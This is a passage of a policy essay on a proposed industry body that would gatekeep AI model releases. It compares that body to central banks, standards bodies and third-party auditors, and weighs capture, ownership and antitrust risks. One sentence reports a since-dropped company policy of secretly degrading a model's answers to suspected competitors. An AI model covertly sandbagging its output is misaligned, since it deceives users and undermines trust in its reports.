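Unlike Majone, Tucker allows delegation of policies that create losers. He objects only when the unelected body makes big choices about who loses. That makes his test easier to pass but vaguer, and he accepts that only politics can settle what counts as political. His own examples are fairly clear, though. Hardly anyone wants high inflation or another financial crisis, but people disagree deeply about environmental policy.

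He would leave a task that fails the tests with elected politicians, who could still take expert advice. If a task passes, he wants the body that takes it on to make decisions by a committee whose members have equal votes and long, staggered terms, and he would not let it impose ruinous fines. A private gatekeeper that got the big cloud companies to stop hosting a developer's model could do as much damage as such a fine.

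### Release decisions in general

"Release only safe models" is a poor goal by Tucker's standards, because no useful model is completely safe and people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Tucker faced a similar problem with financial stability, and proposed that politicians approve a level of resilience so that banks can keep providing essential services under stress. Legislators could require a model's safeguards to withstand a specified number of hours of work by skilled attackers. The public would then have a definite standard, but it would also need to see the results. Confidential reviews of AI models share a weakness that Tucker criticises in bank supervision. He calls it a "trust us" system because supervisors keep the condition of banks secret, so outsiders can't judge their work until a bank fails.

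Majone would also want someone else to set the limits of the gatekeeper's task, but the body Hassabis proposed would set its own. In 1998, Majone defended the EU partly by arguing that the Maastricht Treaty had stopped it from continually extending its powers. If the proposed body could also coordinate a slowdown of AI development, as Hassabis suggested, its decisions would affect investors, workers and whole countries, which is far too much for a narrow technical mandate.

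Public preferences about access to AI aren't settled either, so the issue looks more like environmental policy than inflation. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to a few private companies deciding who may work on the most advanced systems. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could secretly degrade a model's answers if the user seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks its deeper mistake was assuming it had the right to decide. He is campaigning for a well-funded open research effort, so he isn't neutral, but many people share his view, and many others think wider access is too dangerous.

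The commitment test is easier to pass, because both developers and governments may be tempted to release a model they had promised to hold back. The test for reliable instruments is much harder to pass, because today's evaluations are weak and many of the outside experts it requires work for AI developers.

Release decisions also distribute risks differently from most drug approvals. A drug mainly endangers the people who take it, who are usually the people it might help. An AI model may help a programmer in one country and a criminal who robs a pensioner in another. A gatekeeper with a general power to approve models would have to weigh gains like the programmer's against losses like the pensioner's for millions of people. Unless a legislature had told it how, it would be making big distributive choices itself.

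SAFA as planned would have no legislature supervising it, so it fails that test. It might do better on esteem, because AI researchers often care a lot about their reputation among colleagues. But those colleagues also admire people who build the most capable models, and a gatekeeper needs officials who would be proud of blocking the release of such a model.

A general veto over releases therefore fails several of Tucker's tests and is too broad under Majone's rule. Specific powers have to be judged separately.

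### A narrow ban on help with biological weapons

Suppose a legislature bans the release of any model that would substantially help someone without specialist training make a biological weapon capable of killing many people. It sets up a gatekeeper to test only for this.

Almost no one disputes the goal. Most countries have joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, and the United States made developing them a crime in 1990. Konwinski, who wants much wider access to advanced AI, also counts biological weapons among its real dangers.

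The word "substantially" is hard to apply. A gatekeeper could ask two groups of volunteers to do harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, and let only one group use the model. If 5 per cent succeed without the model and 30 per cent succeed with it, the model clearly helps a great deal. Smaller effects are much harder to detect. The gatekeeper would need about 435 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that a model doubled success from 5 to 10 per cent, using the usual standard of statistical significance. Legislators could decide how large an increase is too large, but experts would have to decide whether the tasks were realistic. Shapiro's worry about discretion therefore still applies, though to a much smaller question than whether a model is safe in general.

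The ban isn't a true Pareto improvement because it leaves some people worse off. A developer may have to delay a model or pay for better safeguards, and a vaccine researcher may not get answers from the model to legitimate questions. These losses are small compared with those from a deadly epidemic, and developers can reduce them by removing the dangerous ability and releasing the rest of the model. Most people would probably not call the ban a big choice about distribution.

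The ban also meets Tucker's commitment test, since a developer that finds the problem just before a launch has a strong incentive to persuade itself that the risk is acceptable. Its instruments are less convincing, because there are still no agreed methods of evaluating biological risks and users can often remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. However, universities and public health laboratories employ many biologists who don't work for AI companies and could check the gatekeeper's methods.

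Exceptions for scientists would need care, because a gatekeeper that decided which laboratories could use an unrestricted model would start to choose who benefits. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens already have to register with the federal government, so legislators could tie access to that register and keep the choice of laboratories with public authorities.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

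In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. About two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

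There was a good reason not to release Mythos Preview to everyone at once. Attackers can use a powerful hacking tool immediately, but defenders need time to repair their systems. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear on how much the model helped find flaws.

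Delaying general release and choosing who goes first are separate decisions, as an invented example shows. Ten organisations each expect to lose 10 from hacking if nobody gets the model. If everybody gets it at once, attackers benefit more than defenders, and each organisation's expected loss rises to 14. If four organisations get it first and repair their own systems, the expected loss for each of them falls to 4, but attackers turn to the other six, whose expected losses rise to 11 each. The result is better if the first four make software that the other six also use, because their repairs then protect everyone.

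| Who gets the model | Loss for each of the first four | Loss for each of the other six | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Everybody at once | 14 | 14 | 140 |
| Four organisations first, for their own systems | 4 | 11 | 82 |
| Four makers of shared software first | 4 | 8 | 64 |

Letting four organisations go first leaves all ten better off than releasing the model to everybody would. But it leaves the other six worse off than keeping the model from everybody would, unless the first four make shared software. So whether the policy counts as efficient depends partly on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If the ten organisations are alike and repair only their own systems, the total is 82 whichever four go first, so the choice of the four affects only who gets the protection. Majone reserves this kind of decision for elected politicians.

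Anthropic could reduce the problem by choosing organisations whose repairs would protect the most other people. This principle is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital should come before a bank, or an American power company before an Indian one. People disagree about such priorities even if they all want less hacking, so Project Glasswing also does badly on Tucker's test of settled preferences.

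Its goal was also harder to monitor than that of a biological weapons ban. "Give defenders a head start" doesn't specify which defenders or how long a head start they should get. Anthropic chose the organisations and later decided when to offer a model of the same class more widely. Nobody outside the company had set a standard in advance for judging these choices.

Tucker's rules for emergencies offer a partial defence of Anthropic's list. He accepts that an independent body may face a danger nobody planned for, but wants it to consult elected politicians before it uses its powers in ways they never imagined. He thinks the European Central Bank should have done this during the euro crisis. If Anthropic had to act quickly and no public body was ready to choose the recipients, a temporary list was better than a general release or leaving the model unused, but a permanent list is harder to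 defend.

A company may also point out that it normally chooses its own customers and owes nobody access to an unreleased product. This is a fair reply as long as other companies sell something similar. It would be weaker if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a common list through SAFA, because an organisation they left out might have no other supplier.

With GPT-5.6, public officials did have a say in who went first. They had no established rules for choosing, so the government could have favoured its friends. But voters could hold an elected administration responsible for the choice, and Congress could have written rules for later choices. A legislature could, for instance, put hospitals, power grids and widely used software first and let technical experts judge which of them had the most dangerous flaws.

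## Private ownership of the gatekeeper

A legislature could set priorities for a private body as well as for a public one, and Majone didn't rule out private organisations. Some of the most important central banks have also had private owners. This weakens what would be many people's first objection to SAFA, that companies shouldn't own a body with so much power over the public.

### Four central banks with private owners

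In 1694 a group of investors lent the English government £1.2 million and received a charter for the Bank of England. The Bank was privately owned until 1946. Its owners elected the governor and directors, who set the Bank's interest rate. This gave the owners full control on paper, but they rarely used it. Walter Bagehot, editor of The Economist, explained in *Lombard Street* (1873) that the directors in effect chose one another. By custom they picked merchants and excluded London's other bankers, whose businesses depended heavily on the Bank's decisions.

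No law capped the Bank's dividend, but Parliament limited its privilege of issuing banknotes, and from 1928 the profits from the notes went to the Treasury. The government could also overrule the Bank when it cared enough. In 1917 the governor, Lord Cunliffe, tried to stop the Treasury from using the Bank's gold in Canada. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, threatened to take over the Bank, and Cunliffe backed down.

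Nationalisation changed less than one might expect. For every £100 of Bank stock, the owners received £400 of 3 per cent government stock, which paid the same £12 a year as their usual dividend. The Crown began to appoint the governor and directors. The Treasury gained the legal power to direct the Bank, but it had already largely decided interest rates since the 1930s.

Private stockholders had more power at the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered for 20 years in 1816. The federal government bought a fifth of the stock, and the President appointed five of the 25 directors. American stockholders elected the other 20, though none could cast more than 30 votes. The charter capped the interest the Bank could charge at 6 per cent but did not cap its dividends.

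President Andrew Jackson's veto of a new charter in July 1832 is the classic attack on such a bank. He objected partly to the profits, since by his estimate Congress was selling privileges worth $17 million to wealthy Americans and foreigners for $3 million. He also objected to how stockholders would control the Bank. Foreign stockholders couldn't vote, so as shares moved abroad, a shrinking group of Americans would choose the directors, who might become able to "elect themselves from year to year". He warned of power "in the hands of a few men irresponsible to the people". But he also wrote that he would cheerfully have designed an acceptable national bank if Congress had asked.

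Some of Jackson's fears proved justified. In 1833 the government's directors complained that the Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, was keeping them off important committees. When Jackson moved the government's deposits elsewhere, Biddle cut lending sharply, partly because he thought a financial squeeze would make Congress renew the charter. Congress did not renew it, and it expired in 1836. Jackson's remedy still relied on private ownership. His administration put the government's money in private banks it had picked, which critics called his "pet banks".

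When Congress created the Federal Reserve, it included private stockholders but gave them very little of what stockholders normally get. A bank that joins must subscribe for stock in its regional Reserve Bank equal to 6 per cent of its own capital and surplus, and pay for half of it. It can't sell the stock or borrow against it. Small banks receive a 6 per cent dividend, and large ones receive less when the interest rate on ten-year government bonds is below 6 per cent. Profits beyond what the Reserve Banks need go to the Treasury. Member banks choose most of each Reserve Bank's directors, but half of those they choose must represent the public. The other half represent the banks, and since 2010 they have had no vote on who becomes the Reserve Bank's president. The Fed's governors in Washington must approve the choice of president.

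Anyone can buy shares in the Swiss National Bank on the stock exchange. Just over half belong to the cantons (Switzerland's regional governments) and the banks they own, and private investors hold most of the rest. The federal government owns none, but it appoints the three people who run monetary policy and six of the eleven members of the council that supervises the bank. Shareholders elect the other five. The law caps the dividend at 15 francs a share, or 1.5 million francs in total. In 2024 the bank made a profit of about 80 billion francs, and the dividend was still 1.5 million. If Parliament wound the bank up, shareholders would get back only the face value of their shares and some interest.

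A private shareholder in the Swiss National Bank can vote only 100 shares, however many they own. Theo Siegert, a German professor, held about 5 per cent of the bank for years but could cast only 0.1 per cent of the votes. Climate campaigners have also bought shares and used speeches at the annual meeting to press the bank to sell its investments in fossil fuel companies, but they couldn't force it to sell.

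### Owning, controlling and profiting

Someone who owns a company normally controls it and keeps its profits, but a law or contract can separate these rights. Siegert owned a sizeable part of a central bank, but he had almost no control over it and received a dividend of about 75,000 francs a year. The Bank of England's owners received good dividends and left control to a circle of merchants. The Second Bank's American stockholders had both the profits and most of the control, and Jackson objected mainly to that combination. A critic of SAFA should therefore ask who would choose the body's decision-makers and who would gain from their decisions, as well as who would own it.

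A member that can leave may have influence beyond what the voting rules give it. In the 1970s hundreds of banks left the Federal Reserve System because the Fed made its members hold large reserves that earned no interest. The Fed worried about losing control of the money supply, and in 1980 Congress solved the problem by applying the reserve rules to banks outside the system too.

### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

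Two of SAFA's founders have tried to separate control from profit inside their own companies. One is Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single special share that carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The general shareholder vote decides the other three seats, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that another special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of that vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the co-founders have about 240 million ordinary shares each. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, so they have far more of the vote than of the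 profits.

The trust has places for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on reappointment, and they choose new trustees themselves. Jackson would have recognised the problem with letting trustees choose one another, although these trustees don't profit from their position as the stockholders of Biddle's bank did.

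Anthropic calls the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI, but the check is indirect. According to the company's stock market filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them. Even the board's role in such a decision is unclear. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas said he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

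A trust with the right to fill most of a board's seats may also lack a majority when the board votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, one of the trust's four board seats was empty and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Amodei could have decided the outcome.

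The trust is also not permanently protected from the people it is meant to check. Under an earlier charter, large enough majorities of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the rules governing the trust were still undisclosed days before the filing. This made it hard for outsiders to judge how independent the trust was.

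OpenAI's overseers have more direct power but also a financial stake. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors. Ordinarily, OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, a power that Anthropic's trust does not explicitly have.

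Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

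The committee's power comes from an agreement that OpenAI made with California's attorney general in October 2025, so the company can't simply drop it but could ask for changes. One expert told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI did so to make a stock market listing easier.

OpenAI's history also suggests that formal control may not be enough. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its legal power to fire Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown of trust rather than a safety dispute, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous model. But directors who did that might well face the same pressure, because the delay would probably cost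 employees and investors money.

### Who would control SAFA

SAFA's founders had not announced its legal form when the plan became public in September. The form would affect whom its directors had to serve. The directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, who would be the three developers. A trade association serves its members' common interests, which would be little better for the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the interests of shareholders, the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to strike that balance. If SAFA took this form, only its founders could enforce its duty to the public.

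A charity would be the best of the common forms. It must serve a public purpose, can't hand its surplus to its founders, and answers to a state attorney general who can take it to court. OpenAI had to accept conditions when it restructured because it had started as a charity. An attorney general wouldn't review each decision about a model, but could act if the founders used SAFA for their own benefit.

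The next problem is who appoints the board. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) asked who would choose the watchdogs. Suppose the three founders each pick one director and jointly pick six independent ones for one-year terms. The independents could outvote the companies by six to three, but the founders could replace all six within a year. Longer terms would help, as would allowing removal only for serious misconduct. But if the founders chose the successors, they would keep much of their influence, and if the directors chose them, the board could become the self-electing group that Jackson feared. The Swiss avoid both problems by having the government appoint a majority of the council. SAFA could ask universities or scientific academies to choose some directors, which would at least take those appointments away from the developers.

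Independent directors could influence rulings on models if they had access to test results and seats on the committee that made the rulings. They could outvote the companies in a close case, or resign and explain why in public, as three of the FDA's advisers did over aducanumab. Without that access, they could end up like the government's directors at Biddle's bank. Former officials such as Condoleezza Rice would also need trustworthy technical advice to challenge a laboratory's account of its own model.

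Even an independent board would have to worry about members leaving. If Google left SAFA, it would take its models and expertise with it, and the board might soften a decision to prevent that. The Swiss central bank doesn't have this problem, because it loses nothing when a shareholder sells. In 1980 Congress bound banks that left the Fed, but SAFA can't do the same to companies that leave it. A long notice period, during which a departing company still had to submit its models, would reduce the threat. The founders would also have to give up the power to dissolve SAFA by agreement. Otherwise they could close a gatekeeper that became too strict and start a more lenient one.

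### Whether private ownership is enough to disqualify SAFA

Private ownership alone doesn't defeat the comparison with central banks. It would matter little if the founders owned SAFA as Swiss investors own their central bank, with no say in who made the decisions and no power to close it. Public ownership wouldn't guarantee good decisions either. The head of a state-owned gatekeeper might approve a model the President wanted released, for fear of being dismissed.

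The objection is much stronger if the founders also appoint the board, write its rules and can dissolve it. SAFA would then resemble the Second Bank more than the Fed, though the President at least appointed a fifth of the Bank's directors. Defenders of SAFA can cite the Fed's private stockholders only if they are willing to put SAFA's founders in a similar position.

Legislatures set the limits on the owners of all four banks, but SAFA's founders would have to set their own. Anthropic's trust shows that a company's founders will sometimes give up the power to choose most of its directors. But Anthropic's founders kept a majority of the general vote and, with the employees, a way to overrule the trust. If SAFA's founders kept a similar power, they could take back control just when its independent directors wanted to block one of the founders' models.

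## Commercial interest in the gatekeeper's decisions

A central bank needs protection mainly from politicians. If SAFA operates without government oversight, it will have more of that protection than any central bank. But developers usually have the most to gain from a particular model's release, so a release gatekeeper needs protection mainly from the companies it judges. An independent board would help, but companies can also influence the gatekeeper through its funding, staff, information and rules.

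### How companies capture a regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, partly because it can keep out new competitors. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss count a regulator as captured only if its decisions repeatedly favour the industry over the public and the industry has worked to bring this about. One lenient decision is therefore weak evidence of capture, because an honest regulator might think that a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

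Funding is the most obvious way for commercial interests to influence a gatekeeper's decisions. A drug company pays the FDA to review an application whether or not the agency approves the drug. SAFA's members, by contrast, might be free to decide each year how much to give. If SAFA had three equal funders and one left over an unwelcome ruling, it would lose a third of its income.

Officials who hope to work for a company later may avoid offending it, and people who used to work there may still see problems as their old colleagues do. The Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its original choice to direct the government's AI testing office, CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). But the field is so small that a rule against hiring former employees of AI companies also excludes many of the people best able to do the job. Banning officials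 from owning shares in AI companies, and making them wait before joining one, would exclude fewer of these people.

A gatekeeper also gets much of its information from developers. They can influence the gatekeeper without lying, by supplying a great deal of reassuring evidence and leaving it to find the worrying parts itself.

Finally, a company that helps write a test can favour one its own models pass. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, observes that AI providers increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, developers can show that a high-risk system complies by following official European standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing those standards came from companies or consultancies. Those members may know the subject best, and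 their presence doesn't prove that the standards are weak. But a company that has shaped the standard has less need to pressure the people who apply it.

### Evidence on who pays the assessor

Credit-rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower won't repay its bonds. They used to sell these grades to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. The Council on Foreign Relations article on AI regulation calls this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluations, and notes that the arrangement undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

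*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of roughly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A change in the economy is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have affected both agencies. S&P's ratings rose only where it had a stronger motive to please the issuer, because the expected fee was larger or the bond was riskier.

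The pattern looks like bias, although the higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, since S&P may have been too harsh before. The study can't show whether the payment itself caused any bias, because an issuer that pays also becomes a customer whose future business the agency wants to keep.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer to separating the two. Polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes the experiment, which covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had engineers repeat some measurements,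 and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

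Auditors earned money under both systems, so payment alone can't explain the false reports. Under the new system, factories could no longer choose their auditor, negotiate the fee or reward a favorable report with more work. However, the new system also included the repeat measurements and bonuses, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from taking away those powers.

The FDA is a different case, because a drug company can't take its application to a more lenient American agency. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews, and the agency agreed in return to meet deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals then began to bunch in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety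 reasons as drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also found errors in the data. The three published corrections but stood by their conclusion, and Carpenter found a similar pattern in a later analysis with other colleagues.

This evidence concerns deadlines more than payment or choice. Congress could have imposed the same deadlines without any fees, and a company can't get its fee back by threatening to go elsewhere. But companies did get faster reviews for their money, so funders can influence a body's work without asking for a particular verdict. An AI gatekeeper would be vulnerable to deadline pressure, since Hassabis's plan allows at most 30 days for a review and a developer may already have announced a launch date. Making a model wait until its tests are finished, even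 past the deadline, would be safer.

The evidence suggests that SAFA could take money from developers if developers had no say in who tested their models and couldn't change the fee after a bad result. A list of approved auditors wouldn't be enough. Gujarat's auditors needed the regulator's approval, and most factories that broke the particulate limit still passed their audits. SAFA could assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat some of the tests, though random assignment would achieve less if only two or three organisations could do the work.

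The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a stricter rule, which would let developers pay for shared testing tools but would fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested" only with money from outside the industry. This makes sense because a biased standard affects every test that uses it, which is worse than one result spoiled by a biased tester. Finding that money would be difficult because SAFA as planned would have no public budget and some large donors to AI safety have also invested in AI companies.

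### Why a refusal may not mean danger

Assessors tend to be too lenient towards whoever pays them, but a consortium that judges its competitors has a reason to be too strict. Suppose the big cloud companies will host a frontier model only if the consortium approves it, and a newcomer applies for approval. Releasing the model would bring the newcomer 10 and its users 12, but it would cost the consortium's members 8 in lost profit and cause expected harm of 8. The net gain would be 10 + 12 − 8 − 8 = 6.

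The members still refuse, because they lose 8 in profit and also bear part of the harm. Their combined share of any harm in the table is assumed to be three-tenths, as in the earlier example of the three laboratories.

| Expected harm | Result for everyone together | Result for the members | Members' decision | Best decision for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +14 | −8 | Refuse | Approve |
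| 8 | +6 | −10.4 | Refuse | Approve |
| 20 | −6 | −14 | Refuse | Refuse |

The members would refuse the newcomer even if its model were harmless, so their refusal is not evidence either way about whether it is dangerous. Someone who put the chance of danger at one in ten before the decision should not change that estimate because of it. Yet in the earlier example, the same three laboratories would have released a model of their own that gained its maker 10 and had an expected harm of 25.

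The newcomer could try to buy the members' consent. If its model is harmless, it can pay them more than the 8 they lose and still keep part of its gain of 10. If the model's expected harm is 8, the members would want at least 10.4, which is more than the newcomer would gain. The users would gain 12, but there may be millions of them, so they would struggle to organise a payment of their own.

Real members wouldn't have to act in bad faith to refuse a rival's model unfairly, because people who stand to lose money if the rival succeeds may honestly find weak evidence against its model convincing. A refusal would be more credible if people with no stake in the market made it, using a published test that the members' own models had also passed. The newcomer could then repeat the test and appeal, though this protection would depend on who chose the test.

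### Three companies that standards bodies shut out

American courts have dealt with this problem many times. Gas companies and appliance makers belonged to the American Gas Association, which tested gas burners and gave a seal to those it approved. Radiant Burners submitted its ceramic burner twice and never got the seal. It alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than some approved ones, and that the association used no objective standard and let competitors influence its decisions. Utilities refused to supply gas for the burner, so customers had little use for it. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed the company to sue under antitrust law but did not decide whether the allegations were true. Cloud providers would have the same kind of power over a model that SAFA hadn't approved as the utilities had over the burner.

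In the Hydrolevel case, two people were enough to misuse a standard. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote a safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Unlike the device sold by the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, it included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the subcommittee responsible for the part of the code that covered these devices. He and the chairman helped draft a question to the society about time delays. The society passed it to the chairman, who prepared an answer implying that devices with time delays were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the answer against Hydrolevel, which eventually went out of business.

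In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it hadn't approved the scheme or profited from it. The Court reasoned that the society had lent these people its reputation and was in the best position to stop them from abusing it. If SAFA let laboratory employees interpret its standards, it would face a similar risk, even if most of them behaved well.

Members can also misuse a vote. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. In 1980 one of its expert panels approved plastic pipe as a cover for electrical wiring, and the proposal went to a vote at the annual meeting. Makers of steel pipe, led by Allied Tube & Conduit, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The companies told the recruits where to sit and directed them by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

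In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected Allied's argument that it had merely lobbied, which antitrust law allows, and upheld a verdict for a maker of plastic pipe. The steel companies had to pack a meeting to win because the association had more than 30,000 members, including firefighters, insurers and academics. Three developers that controlled SAFA's board wouldn't need to pack a meeting to get the decision they wanted.

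### Hovenkamp's case for a standards body

Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading scholar of American antitrust law, applied these cases to AI in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), just before the plans for SAFA became public. He argues that competitors cannot be trusted to set the pace of innovation, because they would choose the most profitable pace, which would almost certainly be much slower than the best pace for society. He therefore expects courts to reject a bare agreement to slow down, unless the threat is serious enough to overcome their usual hostility to such agreements.

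He is probably right about the companies' motives, but it doesn't follow that they would release models too slowly. Developers under competitive pressure may release models faster than they would like, and the public bears most of the harm. In the example of the three laboratories, an agreement made everyone better off when the expected harm was 40, but it would have made everyone worse off if the models had been safe and the laboratories had only wanted to save money.

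Hovenkamp prefers a well-run standards body to legislation, which he thinks is too slow and too exposed to interest groups. The United States has about 600 private standards organisations. Courts have become much more tolerant of them since *Radiant Burners* and now usually apply the "rule of reason", which means examining an agreement's effects on competition before condemning it. A body that covers a whole industry will normally have enough market power for antitrust law to matter, so the main issue is its conduct.

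Hovenkamp's model is *Eliason v. National Sanitation Foundation*, an appeals court decision about commercial refrigerators. The foundation had published objectively reasonable requirements that manufacturers could follow before they sold anything. A manufacturer whose design the foundation rejected had to show either that the foundation had discriminated against it or that the scheme as a whole was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable. Hovenkamp adds that members of a standards body may agree not to deploy a product the body has found unsafe.

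SAFA could therefore lawfully set standards, and perhaps hold back its members' models, if it had clear criteria and applied them equally. But a court that upheld such an arrangement would be ruling only that it didn't unlawfully harm competition. Antitrust law doesn't settle how much risk the public should bear or who should decide.

### The argument over an antitrust exemption

Anyone who wins an ordinary antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even a small chance of losing such a case could keep laboratories from cooperating when their plans are legal. His examples of cooperation include sharing information about accidents, testing one another's models, and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. In a joint evaluation in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic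 focused on models they had already released. Lawfare suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The subject drew much more attention on 12 September, when Dario Amodei proposed that the industry slow down together. He asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed his proposals the same day, though Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

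Four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that a joint slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. They don't object to each company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption. To win, they will have to prove that the companies did more than praise one another's ideas in public.

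The companies' request for an antitrust exemption found little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies seeking both safety rules and antitrust exemptions were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to protect the companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

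A laboratory can want both rules and an exemption in good faith. If it fears losing customers by waiting alone, it would welcome either a law that binds everyone or an agreement with its rivals. But a cartel that wanted to slow down and save money would ask for the same exemption. Officials can't tell the two apart from the request, so they have to look at what the exemption would allow.

Antitrust experts disagreed mainly about how much help the companies needed. Most of those quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" stating whether the department intends to challenge the plan. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety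 work than the debate suggests. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, has asked the agencies for clearer guidance on standards and safety testing.

One of the Chamber's experts raised a harder problem, based on a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that engineers who competed on price would produce dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept harm from competition as a defence. On that reasoning, a group of laboratories couldn't defend a slowdown by proving that competition made AI dangerous. It could more easily defend a standard that helped customers judge how safe a model was, since that would improve competition.

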